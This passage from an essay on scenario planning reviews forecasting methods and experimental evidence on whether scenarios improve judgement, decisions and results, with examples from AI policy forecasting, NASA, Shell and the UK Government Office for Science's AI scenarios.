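The method depends on asking informative questions. Growth above 10% would have been strong evidence for a triumphant China, but it was so unlikely that observers learned almost nothing when it didn't happen. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. The company's date is about two years away, so it could ask forecasters about the paths directly as well as about the signposts, which someone planning for 2050 could not do.

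Page and colleagues tried a version of the method at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Their project, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students, and three scenarios for 2025:

| Scenario | US-China tensions | American AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | Rise | Booms |
| Virtually Integrated | Fall | Booms |
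| Domestic & Securitized | Rise | Declines |

(They left out the fourth combination as unlikely, so the set was not exhaustive.)

The team divided each scenario into trends and found statistics for each trend. For tensions, it used trade, visas for Chinese visitors, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. It then compared the crowd's forecast with a simple projection of past data:

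trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% interval

For trade in 2021, the crowd expected $142 billion less than the projection. Dividing that difference by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 towards higher tensions. The average departure over the four statistics was 0.6. The crowd also expected the Pentagon to spend more on AI than past trends implied. Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

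Page and colleagues' own table could support the opposite conclusion. Advertisements for remote software jobs had a departure from trend of 5.2 during the first year of the pandemic, and growth in remote work was a sign of the Virtually Integrated scenario. Adding up the published departures for and against each scenario puts Virtually Integrated well ahead. Page and colleagues wisely declined to calculate such totals, because the results would have depended too much on the choice of statistics and weights. A departure from trend shows that something unusual is happening, but it is not a probability and doesn't measure how much more likely the change would be in one scenario than in another.

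### Finding questions that would change people's minds

For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute sought better forecasting questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, by 2100. The interviewer then asked for earlier events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change this estimate, and for further events that would matter if the first ones happened. The answers form a branching diagram, or *conditional tree*.

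The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and how their estimate of the probability of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen. These estimates give each question's *value of information*, which is how much a person expects their forecast to change, on average, when they learn the answer. A question scores low if the event would be shocking but will almost certainly not happen, or if it is likely but would not change the forecast.

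The company can calculate a simple measure of how informative each event would be. Learning whether a chamber passes a bill by the end of 2027 would change its estimate of path A's probability by about 20 percentage points on average. Learning whether the Senate holds a well-publicised hearing on AI would change it by about 2.4 points. By this measure, the vote is about eight times as informative.

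McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews to the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored 6.3% of the theoretical maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

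The ratio of nine is less impressive than it sounds, because the websites had not tried to find questions that were informative about extinction and so were easy to beat. Only eight people made the estimates, working quickly and with very small probabilities. They reported how much they *expected* to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they will until the answers start to arrive in 2030. Still, the result supports the view that popular questions are often poor signposts, and that asking people what would change their minds is a good way to find better ones.

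The interviews also showed that people with different views look for different evidence. The experts, who were very worried about AI, placed high value on questions about whether developers could make it reliably follow human intentions, while the more sceptical superforecasters cared more about actual harm. A list of signposts from only one group might not change the other group's views, whatever happened. The process was expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

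### Panels that forecast within a scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's forecasts of when rapid AI progress might arrive appear in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In a later survey, from May and June 2026, the institute asked what would follow if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

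The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

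The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. By 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, but from a much lower base.

Conditional forecasts like these avoid much of the dispute about scenario probabilities. A ministry can weight the two columns by its own estimate of how likely rapid progress is. It should not assume, however, that slowing AI down would reduce the risk from the right-hand figures to the left-hand ones. The experts may think that rapid progress would come with other things, such as a race between countries, that raise the risk by themselves.

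A regulator would learn more from forecasts conditional on policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether anything they do would change that. They recommend asking how AI progress would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Answers to such questions are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy a government didn't follow.

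In the same LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The company can't use these figures directly as probabilities for path A, because the survey question differs from path A in two ways. It counts a European restriction, which path A does not, and it excludes an American law that no regulator has yet used, which path A includes.

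The criteria were tested on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both models, so the institute did not count the order as a restriction on a first release. The company would not have counted it either, because path A requires a new federal law and the government had used its existing export-control powers. Both decisions follow from the criteria as written. But the order would have contradicted any lobbyist who had told the managers in May that Washington would not interfere with frontier models before 2028.

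Forecasts also have to reach the people who make decisions. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition that gave entrants forecasts on five AI scenarios, including workforce effects and autonomous weapons, and a four-page template like those British officials use to advise ministers. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* explains the format with the example of an official who must recommend something within two days and can spend only a quarter of an hour reading the brief. Such an official has no time to infer a probability from a long narrative but will still act on some estimate of it.

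## How well scenario planning has worked

Suppose the company in the worked example plans with its four paths and then does better than its competitors. Its managers may conclude that scenario planning works, but that could mean any of four things:

| Claim | In the company's case | What a fair test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios improve judgement | Managers estimate the chance of a federal law more accurately | People who forecast the same events without scenarios |
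| Scenarios improve decisions | Managers improve the safety records before they hire lawyers | Managers with the same problem and another planning method |
| Scenarios improve results | The company earns more | Similar companies that did not use scenarios |
| Scenarios contain what later happens | The country ends up on a path the company had described in detail | A set fixed in advance, with rules for what counts as a match |

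People often use evidence for one claim about scenario planning to support another. For example, Shell's 1972 scenarios included a sharp rise in the oil price, which is evidence that scenario planning can anticipate major changes but doesn't show that Shell made money from the scenarios.

### Judgement

When people estimate something uncertain, such as next year's profit margin, they usually give too narrow a range. In 1993, Schoemaker tested whether scenarios help. MBA students estimated ranges for quantities in strategic problems they chose themselves, and their ranges grew wider after they worked with scenarios. The study had no control group, so some students may have widened their ranges just because they were asked to think again.

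Schoemaker suggests that scenarios counteract one bias with another. People are too confident in the future they already expect, and a detailed story offsets this by making an unlikely future seem more likely than it is (the conjunction fallacy). If that is right, the improvement depends on the two errors being about the same size, and there is no guarantee that they will be.

By contrast, a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, which had a control group, found that psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts, up to five decades ahead, of such things as Chicago's murder rate.

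In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Framing bias is people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

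Experts with a real decision to make may behave differently from students. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran workshops at a state transport department, a seaport and a federal transport agency in the United States (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). The participants were mostly executives and government planners, and the agencies wanted their advice on investments for the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, the experts recommended for or against each investment three times: before seeing any scenario, after a morning spent on one scenario, and after an afternoon discussion of the whole set.

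The scenarios led experts at the port to change 69% of their answers by the end of the day, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. Confidence hardly changed at the state department either.

The morning results are less reassuring. The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random, so nobody had reason to think their own scenario especially likely. Yet at the port, when experts changed their answers about investments that were useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that were wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Part of this pattern may be circular, because the same experts had just voted on which investments were useful or wasteful. But it fits the older finding that people start to believe a story once they have imagined it in detail.

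Tetlock tested whether scenarios make political experts more accurate. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up. At first the experts' probabilities added up to 100%. When they then gave probabilities to more specific futures, with different combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results and economic trouble, the average total rose to 158%.

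Tetlock calls experts who combine many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but in the scenario exercise their probabilities rose to a total of 209%. When their numbers were adjusted to add up to 100% again, the foxes were less accurate than before the exercise and no better than the hedgehogs. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most.

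Canada stayed together, so an exercise about how it might break up was likely to make forecasts worse. The separatists lost Quebec's 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, and if the vote had gone slightly differently, the exercise might have looked like good preparation. The totals above 100% are better evidence of a fault because they would be wrong whatever happened to Canada.

This fault may be fairly easy to correct. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. The scenario course encouraged people to consider more possible futures, but also warned them not to overpredict change or let probabilities add up to more than 100%.

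The group given scenario training forecast more accurately over the following year than the untrained group, and the group given probability training did better still. Mellers and colleagues report Brier scores, where lower is better, for three ways of working and three stages of each question. The simple average of these scores was 0.36 without training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training, so scenario training reduced the error by about 5% and probability training by about 13%.

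This experiment is probably the best evidence that scenario thinking can improve forecasting accuracy, since it was large and randomised. But the questions stayed open for only about 100 days on average, so the result may not apply to forecasts of AI regulation two years ahead. Tetlock, one of the researchers, later told a class for Edge (2015) that practice at making forecasts probably matters more in the long run than a short course.

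### Decisions

Scenarios seem to make people prefer more flexible plans. In the workshop at the federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how the government should invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for each kind without choosing projects. The experts chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The share choosing the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

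The three workshops had no control groups because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Discussing transport for a day without scenarios might have had some of the same effect. The significance tests also treat the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from 27 people who had spent the day talking to each other. Flexibility is not always an improvement, since an agency with a failing bridge needs to repair it whatever happens.

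A business simulation comes closer to testing whether scenario planning improves decisions. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players had to give up a strategy that had worked before to win. Those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch, apparently because they came to believe in the new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Because the game rewarded switching, it couldn't show whether scenarios also persuade people to change when they shouldn't, as Tetlock's results suggest they might. Testing that would require a second version in which the old strategy was still the best.

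Evidence from real organisations is mostly anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated, global market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops in 2001. Nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenario. The article describes evidence beyond such anecdotes as "almost nonexistent".

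The 2026 special issue of *California Management Review* that Chermack and colleagues introduce includes a more detailed case by González and Heracleous. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston asked for a 20-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that connected NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which assumed the centre would keep its dominant role.

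The centre later formed partnerships like those in the integrator future, and in 2020 a private company, SpaceX, carried NASA astronauts into orbit. The scenarios had therefore included an important development, but they did not influence the decision the director had ordered them for. González and Heracleous believe the exercise changed how people at the centre thought. That is plausible, but the lead researcher had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, and NASA's own contracts with private companies would have pushed the centre in the same direction.

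In the same issue, Wade and colleagues examined 24 large Australian companies' reports on their use of climate scenarios. Most said little about how they had built the scenarios or what they had done with them, and only some described a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. Wade and colleagues call this "box-ticking". The companies may have kept some decisions confidential, but they had good reason to mention any that would impress investors.

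The Government Office for Science says British departments have used the 2023 AI scenarios widely, but it does not say which decisions the scenarios changed. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) recommended stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" policy, one that would help in every scenario. Yet at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the joint declaration. This was only one decision, but it shows that a government can set aside a recommendation that does well in every scenario because of something the scenarios leave out, such as its wish to stay close to Washington.

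### Results

Shell is the usual example of scenarios improving a company's results. Its scenarios included the rise in the oil price but, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, did not focus on war, which triggered the rise.

It is much less clear how much this helped Shell. The best-known account comes from Pierre Wack, who led the work. According to the publisher Berrett-Koehler, he retired from Shell, spent 1982 to 1984 at Harvard Business School and wrote two prize-winning articles for *Harvard Business Review*. McKiernan (2016) writes in *Prospective thinking* that the method had "varying success levels" inside Shell before its senior planners began to promote it. Even Phadnis and colleagues, who complain about the lack of evidence for scenario planning, present Shell's 1973 success as fact, citing Wack.

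This insider's account may be accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scenarios. The rise in the oil price increased profits at most large oil companies, whether or not they had expected it. Finding out what the scenarios contributed would require comparing Shell with a company that had similar oil fields, refineries and tankers but no scenarios. Other companies adopted scenarios without such a comparison, and by 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies reported using them.

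Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, did compare companies, though they studied foresight in general, which includes more than scenarios. For each company they estimated how much foresight it needed in 2008 and how much it had, and then looked at its performance in 2015. Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance* gives the sample as 70 large European firms. The main results appear in slides by Rohrbeck (2018):

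| Group | Foresight in 2008 | Profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | As much as needed | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | Somewhat too little | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | Far too little | 10% | −1% |
| Neurotic | More than needed | 9% | −6% |
| All firms | | 12% | 25% |

The vigilant companies' market value grew three times as much as the average, which seems too large an effect for a planning method alone. According to Aarhus University, only one company in five prepares systematically for the future. If that was also true of the 70 companies studied, only about 14 were vigilant, and a few very successful ones could have raised the group's average considerably.

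The more serious objection is that well-run companies may do more foresight. Measuring foresight seven years before performance does not remove this problem, because a company that was well run in 2008 was probably still well run in 2015. Its profits could be due to good products or sound finances rather than foresight. Phadnis and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned more.

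The neurotic companies' results are some evidence against the idea that companies practise foresight only because they are already successful. If that were so, these companies, which have more foresight than they need, should have done well, but they did worst. EDHEC's *Ways to take action* quotes Rohrbeck's explanation that companies too concerned with the future neglect the present. Another possible explanation is that the neurotic group may contain many companies from quiet markets, where companies need less foresight and also tend to grow slowly.

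Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. In 2014 Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on scenarios and managers' judgement, all with students, and noted that recent surveys of the field mentioned no empirical tests. In 2026 Chermack and colleagues, who include Phadnis and Schoemaker, wrote of the method's "proven advantages". Their special issue doesn't support such a strong term, because none of its four articles compares organisations that used scenarios with similar ones that did not. The articles cover the NASA case, the Australian reports, intuition, and combining scenarios with financial models.

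### Coverage

In hindsight, it is easy to find something in a set of scenarios that resembles what happened. In December 2004 the US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for American officials, published *Mapping the Global Future*, with four scenarios for 2020. One described a new caliphate with wide appeal. Islamic State proclaimed a caliphate in 2014, but few Muslims accepted it. The council also warned that a pandemic could stop globalisation by halting travel and trade. That was a good warning, but it was outside the four scenarios, so an official who tested a policy only against them would have missed it.

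Scenarios can also include an event but miss its most important consequence. Abdelwahed and colleagues used their program, Polyscene, to generate scenarios for the Suez Canal from the situation in January 2021. The set included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. It did not include the production stops of January 2024, although the exercise was meant to show how a closed route would affect a manufacturer's stock of parts.

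The British AI scenarios are a useful case because the office that wrote them later replaced them and explained the changes. The 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early for any of them to have failed completely, but some parts already look more accurate than others.

In 2023 the Government Office for Science expected a few large companies to dominate frontier AI for the next few years. They still do, but they already did in 2023, so this was not difficult to predict. The Office also thought highly capable open models might emerge, and by 2026 it estimated that an open-weight model had taken about three months to match the best closed ones. It warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and in 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

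"AI Disappoints" has matched events least well. In that scenario, AI improves more slowly than many people expected and investors lose interest. By the office's figures, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and investment by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The office now considers it unlikely that AI will "conclusively disappoint". In its replacement, Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code.

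The office also had to correct how it expected AI to affect jobs. In the first set of scenarios, businesses replaced workers with systems built for particular tasks. In the new set, general-purpose AI can do most of what a remote worker does.

The Government Office for Science compares the two sets in Annex C of the 2026 edition. The scores below come from the two reports, with the 2023 score first. (Labour displacement had no score of its own in 2023.)

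| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
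| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Ten of the 20 scores in the four matched pairs changed. Annex C mentions only six of these changes, and it gives Slow Burn's access score as rising to 2, while the scenario itself gives 3. The changes are also hard to interpret because the office redefined the scales, so a more capable system can now get a lower score. For example, Open Frontier's capability score is two points lower than that of "Wild West", although Open Frontier's AI outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity.

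The access column shows a weakness in the original method. Every 2023 scenario scored either 1 or 5, meaning access was either very restricted or very open. By 2026 actual access was in between, with a few companies in the lead and open-weight models a few months behind. Planners who use only the two extremes of each uncertainty can easily miss such mixed outcomes. The new set covers the middle better, with access scores of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5.

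The first set also had no scenario with a cooperation score above 3, partly because the office deliberately left out any largely benign future. Augmented Growth later filled this gap, but people who had already used the first set had no such scenario to help them ask what the government should do if AI went fairly well.

Not every change was an improvement. The office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" because they overlapped. But their scores differed by a total of 11 points, calculated as in section 3, which was the second-largest difference in the 2023 set. Both had very capable AI, but the safety score was 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The merger therefore caused the problem described in section 3, where Take-Off combines the fastest progress with the least secure systems.

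### Lessons for a scenario team

Scenario teams should include outsiders, but the people who will make the decision need to take part from the beginning. At the Johnson Space Center, outsiders described a future that the leaders had dismissed, and the leaders rejected it when they saw the finished scenarios. This is only one case, but the experiments give some support. In the port workshop, experts changed 71% of all their answers after working with one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been certain of beforehand. A single briefing at the end is therefore unlikely to persuade the most confident managers. Chermack and colleagues also report Wade's argument that companies may learn less if they leave the work to consultants.

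A team that wants probabilities should train its members before they start. The volunteers in the tournament improved after 45 minutes of training. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards so that they add up to 100% is not enough, because Tetlock's foxes did that and were still less accurate than before the exercise.

None of these studies tested how many scenarios are best. One is too few, because the port's experts moved towards whichever scenario they had spent the morning on, so everyone should see the whole set before recommending anything. A very long list is also risky, because the total probability that Tetlock's experts assigned rose when he divided the future into many branches. Most workshops produce three to five scenarios, but the only justification for that number is that it suits a day's discussion.

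The British experience suggests that AI scenarios need a review at least once a year. The first set was more than a year old when the office published it, and the office had rewritten all of it within 14 months of publication. At each review, the team can check which assumptions have failed and rewrite the scenarios only if a failure would change a decision. Participants may need a reminder too, because Phadnis and colleagues tested people on the day of the workshop and do not know how long the effect lasts.

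There seems to be no good count of how often monitoring stops after publication, but the reasons it would stop are easy to see. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that organisations cannot repeat a workshop every time conditions change, and that few can afford a permanent foresight team. A company that writes scenarios to satisfy a reporting rule, as some of the Australian firms did, has finished its task once it publishes the report. Aarhus University says only one company in 20 adjusts its course in response to expected changes in its market, so even good monitoring may not change what a company does.

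The British office did return to its scenarios, but Annex C compares the old ones with the new ones rather than with events. When a team publishes scenarios, it can prepare to check them against events by naming the person who will keep the log of signposts, setting aside paid time for that work and setting the date of the first review.
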